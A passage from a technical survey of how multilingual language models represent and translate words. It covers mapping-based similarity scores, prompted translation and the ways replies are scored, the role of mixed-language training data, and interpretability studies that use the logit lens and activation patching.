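In multilingual BERT the gain was much smaller. The plain nearest neighbour was correct for 3.6% of the words, and the shift raised this to 10.5%. A correct word was among the top ten for 24.4% before the shift and 46.3% after it. The search covered the model's entire vocabulary except the source word, so words from the wrong language could rank above the translation. The test also left out words of more than one token, which reduced the list to 452 pairs for Spanish and 42 for Korean. When the same model was given a fill-in-the-blank sentence asking for the translation, it scored 44.9%, so a model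 with a low nearest-neighbour score can still produce many correct translations.

The hidden states of large language models also strongly reflect the language of the text. According to *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a classifier identified the language from the hidden states of six models with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the embeddings. This supports comparing scores with and without the language averages, although it does not show how much the averages distort the ranking.

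For a word of several tokens, the tester must also decide how to pool the tokens' hidden states into one vector. Most large language models read from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. They artificially split common English words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the last piece's hidden state with the model's table of embeddings. At layer 15 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B, the closest embedding was that of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. The share fell in later layers, possibly because those layers are more involved in predicting the next token.

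Kaplan and colleagues used activation patching on words that the model normally splits into several tokens. They copied the last token's hidden state into a prompt where the model had to repeat a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word in up to 64% of cases. It failed with every layer for 22.6% of the words, so the last token may not hold the complete word in those cases.

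Other studies also find that models join a word's tokens in the early layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, locate this joining in layer 1 of the same model for English. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes how, in the early layers, the last token of a word loses information about the individual tokens.

These results favour the last token, taken from a layer after the joining and well before the end. But two studies of longer texts favour the average over all tokens. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared ways of pooling colour descriptions and found that the last token could be unstable and depended on the model. The average also worked better in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), but there it was used to capture which language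 a text is in. The last token of a longer text may be a full stop, which a single word doesn't have. So the last token still seems the better choice for single words, but none of these studies compared the two on word translation.

Recent studies of large language models often skip the ranking and report only average cosines. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, averages the hidden states of each prompt and compares prompts with their translations at every layer. But the cosine may be high for unrelated texts too. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine of sentences that are not translations of each other. The remaining difference was largest in the middle layers. These are higher up than the best layers for single words in BERT, so a layer that suits one model and one kind of text may be a poor choice for another.

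### Perfect scores without anything shared

A score that depends on a mapping can't show that a model shares anything between languages. The clearest demonstration is Denisová and Rychlý's experiment with two sets of vectors for Czech words, which were disguised so that the sets had no spellings in common. Both sets came from the same 170 million or so tokens of Czech Wikipedia, but they shared no parameters.

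The experiment covered seven versions of three programs on 10,000 words, with vectors of four sizes and three lengths of training. Versions that learned from 5,000 word pairs mostly scored between 98% and 100%, as did versions given no pairs. RCSLS was the weakest of these programs and fell to 85.6% in one setting. Only the mapping and their shared source text linked the two sets of vectors.

A program can score 0 because it found no starting point, even when the layouts match. One version of the MUSE program, which comes with the MUSE dictionaries, scored 0 in all 12 settings because it starts from words spelled identically in both languages, and the disguise had left none. Other programs aligned the same vectors almost perfectly, so the layouts still matched as well as before. VecMap's version for identical spellings should have had the same problem, but it scored at least 98.8% in every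 setting except one, where it also scored 0.

Results from language models also suggest that a mapped score doesn't measure sharing. Over ten language pairs, Vulić and colleagues' best average MRR was 0.410 for separate BERT models, each trained on a single language, and 0.277 for multilingual BERT. The separate models scored higher even though they share nothing. Vulić and colleagues attribute the difference to multilingual BERT's limited capacity, which it has to divide among more than 100 languages. Separate large language models also show some similarity across languages, though the effect is weaker. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gave English texts to one model and their German translations to another, and the texts still had somewhat similar neighbours in both, especially in the middle layers.

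A high score after mapping therefore supports only claim (a), a similar layout. A test of claim (b), closeness, has to leave out the mapping. Shifting the language averages is a compromise that needs no word pairs, but it can succeed only if the two languages differ mainly by a constant offset.

### When a mapping fails

Layouts can also differ too much for a program to match them. Søgaard and colleagues took ten random samples of frequent English nouns, linked each noun to its nearest neighbours and did the same with their Spanish translations. The English and Spanish networks were identical in only one of the ten samples.

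To measure how different two networks are, they represented each as a matrix called the Laplacian, which records how many links each word has and which words they lead to. They then compared the matrices' largest eigenvalues, numbers that summarise the overall shape of a network:

Δ = Σ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

Here λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ are the i-th largest eigenvalues of the two matrices. Δ is 0 for networks of the same shape, but it can also be 0 for networks of different shapes.

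Søgaard and colleagues compared Δ with the scores of Conneau and colleagues' program, which fits a mapping without any word pairs. It trains a second network to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors and adjusts the mapping until the second network can no longer do so. They also fitted a Procrustes mapping to words with identical spelling in both languages:

| Language pair | Δ | P@1, no word pairs | P@1, identical words as pairs |
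|---|---|---|---|
| English-Spanish | 2.07 | 81.89% | 82.62% |
| English-Polish | 2.56 | 46.83% | 52.63% |
| English-Turkish | 3.14 | 32.71% | 39.22% |
| English-Greek | 5.01 | 0.07% | 42.96% |
| English-Estonian | 6.61 | 0.00% | 31.45% |
| English-Finnish | 7.33 | 0.09% | 28.01% |

Across eight language pairs, the score without word pairs fell as Δ rose, with a correlation of −0.89. But the near-zero scores make the layouts look less alike than they are. When the program started from words that were identical in both languages, the same vectors gave 31.45% for Estonian and 42.96% for Greek. Even without those words, about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek scored as well as Turkish. The layouts were therefore similar enough for a partial match, which the program usually failed to find.

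Differences in training text or algorithm can also cause a mismatch. The English-Spanish score dropped to almost zero when the English vectors came from one kind of text and the Spanish vectors from another, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. It dropped to 0.00% when Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm, although these vectors did about as well as the old ones on a test of Spanish word similarity.

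Vector size also affects the score. With 40 numbers per word instead of 300, the score without word pairs rose from 0.00% to 13.53% for Estonian but fell from 81.89% to 50.33% for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the larger vectors pick up rare peculiarities of each language. In line with this, *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) found that two languages' networks become more alike with fewer dimensions. The drop for Spanish suggests that the smaller vectors also lose details that help tell words apart.

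## Scoring by asking the model to translate

A tester can also ask a model that writes text for the translation directly. This tests claim (c), production on request. The prompt often starts with a few finished examples, which makes it a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has none. Dumas and colleagues gave five examples, in this form:

```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
...
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
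English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the right continuation is "nuage". The tester doesn't need word vectors or a mapping, but still has to decide which replies count as correct.

### Three ways to score the reply

The strictest method is exact match, which compares the reply with one listed word. It rejects "le nuage" (the cloud) and any synonym.

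The second method accepts any word from a set of valid translations. Li and colleagues take the first word of each of the model's most likely continuations, choose the first of these words that appears in a large target vocabulary, and count it as correct if the lexicon lists it. The scoring in *ChiKhaPo* is more generous. It accepts a listed word inside a longer reply, such as "El encanto" for "encanto" (charm), and English synonyms from WordNet. To allow for other forms of a word, it also accepts replies whose spelling is at least 75% similar to a listed translation. A manual check of 283 replies found error rates of 2.5% in each direction. However, the similarity rule compares only spelling, so it can accept words with the wrong meaning. It accepted "Egipto" (Egypt) for "egipcio" (Egyptian), and by the usual formula "horse" is 80% similar to "house".

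The third method measures the probability of the translation's first token, which for "nuage" is "nu", without having the model generate text. Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the valid words they find in BabelNet. The score is graded, so a model still gets some credit when it gives a wrong word a slightly higher probability.

The method fails when two words begin with the same token. Suppose a model gives "nu" a probability of 0.50 but would usually continue with "nuit" (night). If the rest of "nuage" is the single token "age", then:

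P("nuage") = P("nu") × P("age" | "nu") = 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

The first-token score is 0.50, five times the probability of the right word. Collisions can also hide the language of the answer. Spanish "nube" and Italian "nuvola" both mean cloud, and if the tokenizer also splits them after "nu", a high probability for "nu" is not evidence that the model is answering in French.

Dumas and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the concepts and languages they compare in a prompt share no first tokens. This prevents confusion between "nuage" and "nube" if both are in the comparison, but not between "nuage" and "nuit" if "nuit" is left out. The rule also excludes pairs of words that start alike in two languages, so the remaining test words probably look less alike than ordinary vocabulary does.

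Probabilities are also hard to compare between models, because some models spread them over more words than others. *ChiKhaPo* includes a related probability score and recommends it mainly for comparing stages in the training of one model.

### What a correct answer requires

Besides any shared meaning, a model needs four things to get a point:

- It has to know that the two words are a pair.
- It has to follow the format.
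- It has to answer in the right language.
- It has to spell the word, one token after another.

Li and colleagues' results show the effect of format. LLaMA-13B's average P@1 rose from 48.7% with zero-shot prompts to 56.9% with five randomly chosen word pairs as examples. Random pairs rarely reveal anything about the tested word, so most of that gain must come from making the task clear. Examples close in meaning to the tested word raised the score further, to 60.2%. For Croatian "gušter" (lizard), the examples were five animal names, which narrows down the answer. Examples can also cause errors. For Italian "eventuale" and "scopre", the model answered correctly without examples but seems to have copied a word from them when they were included.

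Some models don't answer in the requested format. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) describes models that wrote explanations instead of translations, which interfered with automatic scoring until the researchers changed the prompts. In *ChiKhaPo*, bloomz-7b1-mt correctly translated 51.2% of single Spanish words into English. When asked to translate Spanish sentences, it got only 9.4% of the words right and often repeated the prompt.

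The wording of a prompt can also affect which language the model answers in. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, English sentences to translate into 44 languages. When zero-shot prompts named the target language in English ("French:"), 69.1% of the output was in the right language. Naming each language in its own language ("Français:") raised this to 97.2%. Quality rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a score out of 100 for how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of characters. With five examples in the prompt, the two wordings did equally well. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean only that the model answered in the wrong language.

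An answer in the wrong language can still have the right meaning. One model in *ChiKhaPo* was asked for the Basque word for "win" and gave "ganar", which is Spanish for "to win". Errors like this can occur even when the model's intermediate layers represent the right concept.

Spelling matters more for longer words because the model has to get every token right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.9 completes a three-token word only 73% of the time.

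### Memorised pairs

A language model could pass this test using a table of memorised word pairs, like those in a printed dictionary. It might contain something like that table, because its training text includes dictionaries.

Briakou and colleagues found that 1.4% of PaLM's training texts mixed English with another language, and extracted over 30 million translated sentence pairs. Their method looks for whole sentences, so it would miss lists of single words.

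In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that about 2.4% of their English-French web text was in documents containing both languages. About 15% of those documents were parallel, meaning they gave the same content in both. Among the largest sources, dictionary sites such as reverso.net supplied about 15% of the parallel material. If these shares hold throughout, dictionaries make up around 0.05% of the text. In a collection of 120 billion tokens, that could still be tens of millions of tokens, more than enough to pair every common word many times.

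It is less clear whether models learn word translation mainly from such pairings. If they do, they should learn a pair sooner when its two words often occur together. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) tested this, leaving out words that a model could translate by copying. It counted how often each word had occurred up to a given point in training, and how often the two had occurred within 150 characters of each other. Together, these counts explained only 8.7% of the variance in when the model first translated a pair correctly. About 3 percentage points of that came from how often the two words occurred together.

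This is evidence against a simple table of word pairs learned by repetition, but it doesn't rule out memorised pairs. One clear dictionary entry may teach a model more than a hundred passages where the two words appear together by chance, yet the entry and each passage count equally. The counts also depend on how close together the words must be. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) counts a word as seen with its translation if both occur in the same 2,048 tokens, which is several pages of text.

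Removing translations from the training data is a more direct test. Briakou and colleagues did this with smaller versions of PaLM, replacing the texts that contained translated sentences with other mixed-language text. They scored translation with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in sequences of one to four words. For zero-shot translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the change lowered the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1, but that of a model with 8 billion parameters only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could evidently learn to translate almost as well from other text, although the filter will have missed some translations.

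### Scores across languages

In 2023, prompting had only just caught up with methods based on word vectors. Li and colleagues tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. LLaMA-13B averaged 60.2% over 20 directions between English, French, German, Italian and Russian, while the best vector method averaged 56.7%. The vector method was trained on 5,000 word pairs, and the examples in LLaMA's prompts came from the same pairs. The vector method did better between Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian, scoring 43.4% to LLaMA's 40.7% with 1,000 pairs.

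One result from that study suggests that the score doesn't measure vocabulary alone. mT0, a version of mT5 trained further on many tasks, including sentence translation, scored 38.1%, while mT5 scored 52.8%. This training seems unlikely to have erased that much vocabulary, so a mismatch with the prompts is a more plausible cause of the lower score.

*ChiKhaPo* extended prompted word translation to 2,746 languages in 2025, using up to 300 lexicon entries per language in its reduced version. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, with 14.0% into English and 3.6% from English. Its scores varied enormously between languages:

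| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 50.0% | 62.1% |
| Czech | 43.8% | 41.9% |
| Bulgarian | 43.0% | 4.6% |
| Hungarian | 28.4% | 51.8% |
| Somali | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Mossi | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia documents in a language, so the same amount of extra text helps a small language more than a large one. Some of the lowest scores may also reflect noisy or incomplete lexicons. All six models in the benchmark date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

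Llama-3.1-8B's Bulgarian scores show how much the direction of translation matters. The model scored 43.0% from Bulgarian into English but only 4.6% from English into Bulgarian. It could evidently connect many Bulgarian words to English ones yet failed to produce the Bulgarian words when asked, so a tester who looked only at translation from English would have concluded that it knew almost no Bulgarian. The scoring accepts synonyms only in English, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. The lexicon doesn't explain it either, because another model, aya-101, scored 48.9% from English into Bulgarian.

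A translation prompt can fail to test translation if it includes the answer, as in *LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026), a study of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with about 9 to 10 million speakers. The paper introduces a lexicon of 7,234 English-Tigrinya entries, which linguists annotated by hand. In its "lexical alignment" task, five of eight models were right every time, and the other three were almost never right. But the prompt contains both the English and the Tigrinya text, and the model only has to write them with an arrow in between. For a single word, a model could get full marks by copying, without knowing any Tigrinya. A model that knows the language well could also score zero if it left out the arrow.

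The same study also has a real translation task, where BLEU ranged from 21.8 for Falcon-10B to 26.5 for mT5-large, which had scored 0 on alignment. These BLEU scores are hard to interpret. The Tigrinya entries average 1.37 words, so most have no multi-word sequences for BLEU to compare, and a BLEU of 26.5 does not mean that 26.5% of the words were correct.

### Training without mixed-language documents

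To find out what mixed-language documents contribute, Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without them. Each model had 1.35 billion parameters and learned English plus French, German or Spanish, from 60 billion tokens of web text per language. For every language pair there were four versions of the training text:

- all the web text
- the same text without any document that mixes the two languages, which removed about 2%
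- the filtered text with only the parallel documents put back
- the filtered text with only the code-switching documents put back, in which the languages alternate without translating each other

The researchers tested all 12 models on translating sentences, not single words, with five examples in the prompt. They also tested question answering across languages. In their version of XQuAD, the passage is in one language and the question and answer are in the other. In MLQA, only the question is in the other language.

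| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD (exact answers) | MLQA (exact answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | 22.3 | 30.4% | 21.7% |
| No mixed documents | 9.8 | 27.5% | 23.2% |
| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5% | 19.7% |

The last three BLEU averages don't quite match the paper's own scores for the six translation directions, which average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the pattern is the same. Translation quality collapsed without the mixed documents. Adding back only the parallel ones, about a seventh of what the filter had removed, restored most of it. Question answering changed far less than translation did.

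The paper also reports stable results on tests of reasoning and language understanding, but these are weaker evidence. Many of the scores were close to chance from the start. On PAWS-X, where a model classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing and guessing gives about 50%, the German scores were 51.9% with the mixed documents and 52.0% without. Most of these tests are also entirely in one language, and a model trained on 60 billion tokens of German may not need English to answer a German question.

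Translation collapsed partly because the model often failed to use the right language. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English into German, 86.6% of the output was in German when the model had trained on all the web text, but only 43.6% was when it had trained without mixed documents. Most of the rest was in English. Even the German output from the model trained without mixed documents had a BLEU of only 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on all the text. It often kept the gist but got details wrong, such as translating "kids" as "Familie" (family).

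Shao and colleagues then looked inside the models, matching translations by cosine similarity without a mapping. They used 2,000 word pairs from MUSE and 3,000 pairs of sentences:

| Layer | Words, all web text | Words, no mixed documents | Sentences, all web text | Sentences, no mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.7% | 19.7% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| 12 | 68.7% | 55.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| 23 | 25.5% | 18.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% |

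Translation skill and shared representation were therefore only partly linked. At layer 12, sentence matching hardly changed while BLEU fell by more than half. Word matching got worse, which fits the loss of detail in the translations. Yet 55.1% of the words still matched their translations at that layer, in models that had seen almost no text with both languages side by side. Testing these models only by asking them to translate would have badly underestimated how much meaning they shared across languages.

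We don't know how far this extends to other models. All four languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so shared spelling may have helped the matching. The models were also small. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM lost little translation ability when Briakou and colleagues removed translations from its training data, so the gap between what a model shares across languages and what it can translate may be narrower in larger models.

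## Tracing a word translation inside the model

Researchers also look inside models while they translate, because a correct translation doesn't show how the model produced it, and two words can have similar hidden states that the later layers never use. One method is to convert the hidden states of intermediate layers into words. The other is to replace those hidden states and observe how the answer changes, and only this method tests what the model uses.

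### The logit lens

A language model normally converts only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. But hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply that final step to any of them. This technique is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For a hidden state h after an intermediate layer, it computes:

P = softmax(U · norm(h))

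Here norm rescales the hidden state h as the model does after its last layer. U is the model's output table, which has one vector per token and is used to compute a score for each token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if h were its last hidden state.

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the three sizes of Llama 2, which were trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one prompt, the model has to translate the French word "fleur" (flower) into Chinese. The last layer gives the correct answer, "花", but some middle layers give the English word "flower".

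To measure this over many words, they needed words that clearly belong to one language. They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, and found 139, mostly nouns. They translated these into German, French and Russian and discarded words that begin with the same token as their English translation, such as French "photographier" (to photograph). This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or use it to fill a blank in a sentence.

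When the model translated into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. All three sizes of the model showed this pattern, as did Mistral 7B, a model from another company. The pattern was the same for the other target languages.

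English also came first when the model only had to repeat a German, French or Russian word. The exception was Chinese, which rose together with English. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Their check on Estonian counts against this explanation. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian behaved much like Chinese in the repetition task.

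### Through English or through concepts

It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the middle layers work with concepts that merely lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. A toy example shows how this could produce the same readings. Give each vector three numbers, one for the concept FLOWER, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for everything else:

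| Vector | Concept | Language | Other | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector of "flower" | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | | |
| Output vector of "花" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | | |
| Middle-layer hidden state | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Last hidden state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The middle hidden state has no English component, but the logit lens ranks "flower" first because the output vector for "flower" has the larger concept component. A model might develop such vectors simply because it was trained on far more English. The third number doesn't affect the scores, so the logit lens can't detect it, although later layers may use it.

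To check how much of a hidden state the logit lens can detect, Wendler and colleagues measured how strongly the state points towards the output vectors, relative to how strongly those vectors typically point towards one another. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, this was about 20% up to layer 70 and rose to 30% as Chinese became the dominant language. Most of a hidden state in the middle layers therefore has little to do with the next token.

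This is compatible with a concept space, but the model could still be translating through English words, because a hidden state could contain the word "flower" along with other information. Ambiguous English words might help distinguish the two explanations. French "coutumes" (traditions) and "douanes" (border checks) both translate to "customs", so a model that passed through the English word should tend to confuse them.

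How much English appears also depends on the model and the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) repeated the translation test with nine languages other than English. English words appeared strongly in Llama 2, less strongly in Aya-23, which Cohere trained to be multilingual, and least strongly in Apertus, a newer and more multilingual model.

They also compared three ways of identifying the language of a hidden state, using exam questions in ten languages other than English:

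- The ordinary logit lens gave a lot of English.
- The tuned lens, which first applies a transformation trained to imitate the last layer, mostly gave the language of the question.
- A statistical model of where each language's hidden states usually lie also favoured the language of the question over English.

The tuned lens may hide a real detour through English because it is trained to predict the final answer, so Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The third method measures something different from the other two, since a hidden state can lie in the region typical of Turkish text and still have an English word as its most likely token. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to show which method is right, so the conclusion that a model works in English depends at least partly on the method used.

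Other recent studies still find the English phase. *OpenSeal* (2026) used the Chinese fill-in-the-blank task to track two 7-billion-parameter models over the course of their training. English dominated around layer 24 throughout training, and Chinese took over in deeper layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that when a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words, such as "the", peaked at 0.47 in layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. In translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and then rose to 0.97. The paper describes the middle layers as defaulting to English and the Latin alphabet. But the input was English in both translations, which may have contributed to the English readings.

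The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because the model isn't trained to decode their hidden states directly with the output table. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) therefore uses only the last ten layers, where it finds pieces of words from other scripts spelled in Latin letters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that the method can't distinguish Japanese from Chinese by token, because the two share many characters. Both papers treat the readings as suggestive, not as evidence of cause.

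### Swapping hidden states between prompts

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to find out which information Llama 2 7B uses, and when. They took two translation prompts with different words and languages. For example, the source prompt asks for the Italian for German "Buch" (book), and the target prompt asks for the Chinese for French "citron" (lemon). Both end with an opening quotation mark. The experiment has three steps:

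1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state of the last token, the quotation mark, after a given layer.
2. Run the target prompt and replace the hidden state of its last token after the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and measure the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and Chinese.

They repeated this for every layer with 200 pairs of prompts. The most likely answer changed twice:

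| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | LEMON | Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | limone | LEMON | Italian |
| From about 16 | libro | BOOK | Italian |

Before layer 12, the swap has no important effect. Dumas and colleagues confirmed this with source prompts that kept the format but paired random words in random languages, leaving no task to infer. Swapping in hidden states from these prompts did no harm in the early layers either. At that stage, the last token's hidden state apparently encodes only that an answer should come next.

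From layer 12, the hidden state contains the output language, so the swap changes that language to Italian. It doesn't yet contain the concept, which the later layers still take from the word "citron" earlier in the target prompt. The model therefore answers "limone", which isn't the correct answer to either prompt. From about layer 16, the hidden state also contains the concept, so the swap replaces both the language and the concept.

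So the model handles language and concept at different stages, but this alone doesn't show that it represents concepts the same way across languages. It could also determine that the answer should be in Italian and then apply a step specific to translating German words into Italian.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

To separate these two explanations, Dumas and colleagues first changed where they made the swap. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the word to be translated, "citron", from a chosen layer through the last layer. With "Buch" as the source, the model gave the Chinese word for book with high probability, so the swap had changed the concept but not the output language. This worked only if the swap began no later than layer 15, because after that the concept had already reached the end of the prompt.

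Pair-by-pair translation can still explain this result. The swapped-in hidden state might represent "German-book", and the model might have a step that translates German to Chinese. The researchers therefore next used five source prompts for the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and five different output languages. They averaged the five hidden states and inserted the average into the French-Chinese prompt.

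If each hidden state is the sum of a shared concept part c and a language part lᵢ, the average over k languages is:

(1/k) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

If the languages share a representation of the concept, averaging across five of them leaves the concept part unchanged and blurs only the language parts. If each language instead has its own entangled representation, the average mixes five different representations and no single translation step fits it, so the probability of the correct Chinese word should fall. The probability rose above the level for a single source prompt.

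Averaging could also help without a common code, because a hidden state partly reflects the five examples in its prompt, and averaging over several prompts would cancel their accidental effects. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-Italian prompts with the same concept but different examples. This brought no increase, so the gain must depend on having several languages. They compare the gain to a majority vote, since some languages express a concept more clearly than others. For instance, German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, whereas Spanish "castillo" means only a castle.

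Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B showed the same improvement. The averaged hidden state also worked outside translation. When the researchers put it into a prompt for a definition, the model's definitions were about as close to those in BabelNet as when the prompt contained the word itself.

These results favour a common code, but they don't rule out a separate translation step for each language pair. If those steps were roughly linear, they could still work after averaging. Each fifth of the mixture might trigger its own step to the same Chinese word, and the contributions would add up. That would require a separate working step for every input language, so a common code remains the simpler explanation.

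The other gap is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. The German-Italian control doesn't address this.

Körner and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For French to English, for example, they averaged over 42 pairs of other languages. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, since a wrong word can share its first token with the right one. In EuroLLM, a European model with 1.7 billion parameters, translation from the averaged hidden state was at least as accurate as ordinary translation for most language pairs. This was already true early in training. Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B gave supporting results for translation into English.

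A patch from the same language pair as the target prompt gave accuracy no higher than that of ordinary translation. This agrees with the earlier control, although here the patch came from a single pair rather than an average. It also suggests that the target prompt's own word still has some influence after the swap.

A higher score after patching does not always mean a better translation. Körner and colleagues had native speakers check the answers. With ordinary prompts, the model could translate French "avocat" as "avocado", and the patch changed this to "attorney", the answer on the reference list. The patch also changed the translation of Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", though both are valid. Averaging had removed the individual word's ambiguity and left the sense that most languages shared. For French "tour", the model had copied the word, and the patch changed the answer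 to "tower". In these cases, the patch supplied a clearer input, so the higher score is weak evidence of how well the model can translate.

### Separate routes for spelling and meaning

A hidden state combines the outputs of many components. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token position to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. Some copy text token by token, and others seem to carry the meaning of a whole word.

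To find the second kind of head, Feucht and colleagues used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched one head at a time and measured whether it made "ax" more likely before the model had written "w". A head that does this must carry more than the next token. These heads attended mostly to the last token of a word, where Kaplan and colleagues found that the model assembles the whole word, whereas the token-copying heads attended to the next token.

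The researchers then disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with averages from random documents. The model saw a numbered list of ten words and had to continue a second list, which contained their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or simply the same words again. In Llama 2 7B, the two kinds of heads had almost opposite effects:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without meaning heads |
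|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Mostly unaffected |
| Copying English words | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Mostly unaffected | Much worse |

Without 32 of its token-copying heads, the model paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied.

Feucht and colleagues then used patching to test whether the meaning heads depend on a particular language. They took the outputs of the top 80 meaning heads from a Spanish-Italian prompt and put them into a Japanese-Chinese prompt. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model often wrote the Chinese word for "child". They also patched another group of heads, which help the model recognise the task, from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one. This changed the answer's language to English but kept the concept the same. However, this second kind of patch failed to turn Chinese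 answers into Italian ones.

The separation between token-copying heads and meaning heads was weaker for single-token words, so token-copying heads may help with some translations. In Pythia 6.9B, which had much less training, disabling the token-copying heads also damaged translation. But the results explain how a model can correctly translate words with identical spelling without using meaning. English copying still worked without the meaning heads, and a model could copy "balustrade" from French into English the same way. The translation lists excluded word pairs that begin with the same token.

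### A right concept and a wrong word

If a model first finds the concept and then puts it into the target language, it can fail at either stage. Bafna, Li and colleagues used the logit lens in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) to estimate how often the second stage causes the failure. They had Aya-23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translate 400 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. The prompts asked for a translation without giving examples.

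They converted each of the last ten layers into words. A word counted as a "translation failure" if the final answer was wrong but an earlier layer had given a correct translation in any language other than the source. When Llama 3.1 had to translate Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, for instance, such a layer might give Vietnamese "chậm", which also means slow. Their main measure is:

translation loss proportion = (wrong answers with a correct earlier layer) / (all wrong answers)

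These were the averages over all target languages:

| Source language | Aya-23 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

The proportion reached 91.1% for Llama 3.1 from Spanish into Marathi. Aya-23's figure for Telugu was low for a different reason: an earlier layer was correct for only 25.3% of the Telugu words, so the model usually failed to understand the input. This method can therefore suggest whether the input or output side of a translation is weak. Weakness on the output side would also fit the results of *ChiKhaPo*, where Llama 3.1 8B did far worse from English into Bulgarian than from Bulgarian into English.

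English accounted for 48.5% of the correct earlier words in Llama 3.1 and only 30.7% in Aya-23. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. Wendler and colleagues could not have seen this because they looked only at English and the target language. This mixture of languages fits a shared concept space better than it fits a model that always translates through English.

The size of the barrier is less certain, because the test was much easier for the earlier layers than for the final answer. For a Spanish word, the earlier layers could match any of roughly 200 listed words across 35 languages, with several attempts allowed. The final answer had to match one of about two listed words in Marathi. Catalan had even fewer listed words, which may partly explain the high figure of 82.3% for Aya-23 from Spanish into Catalan.

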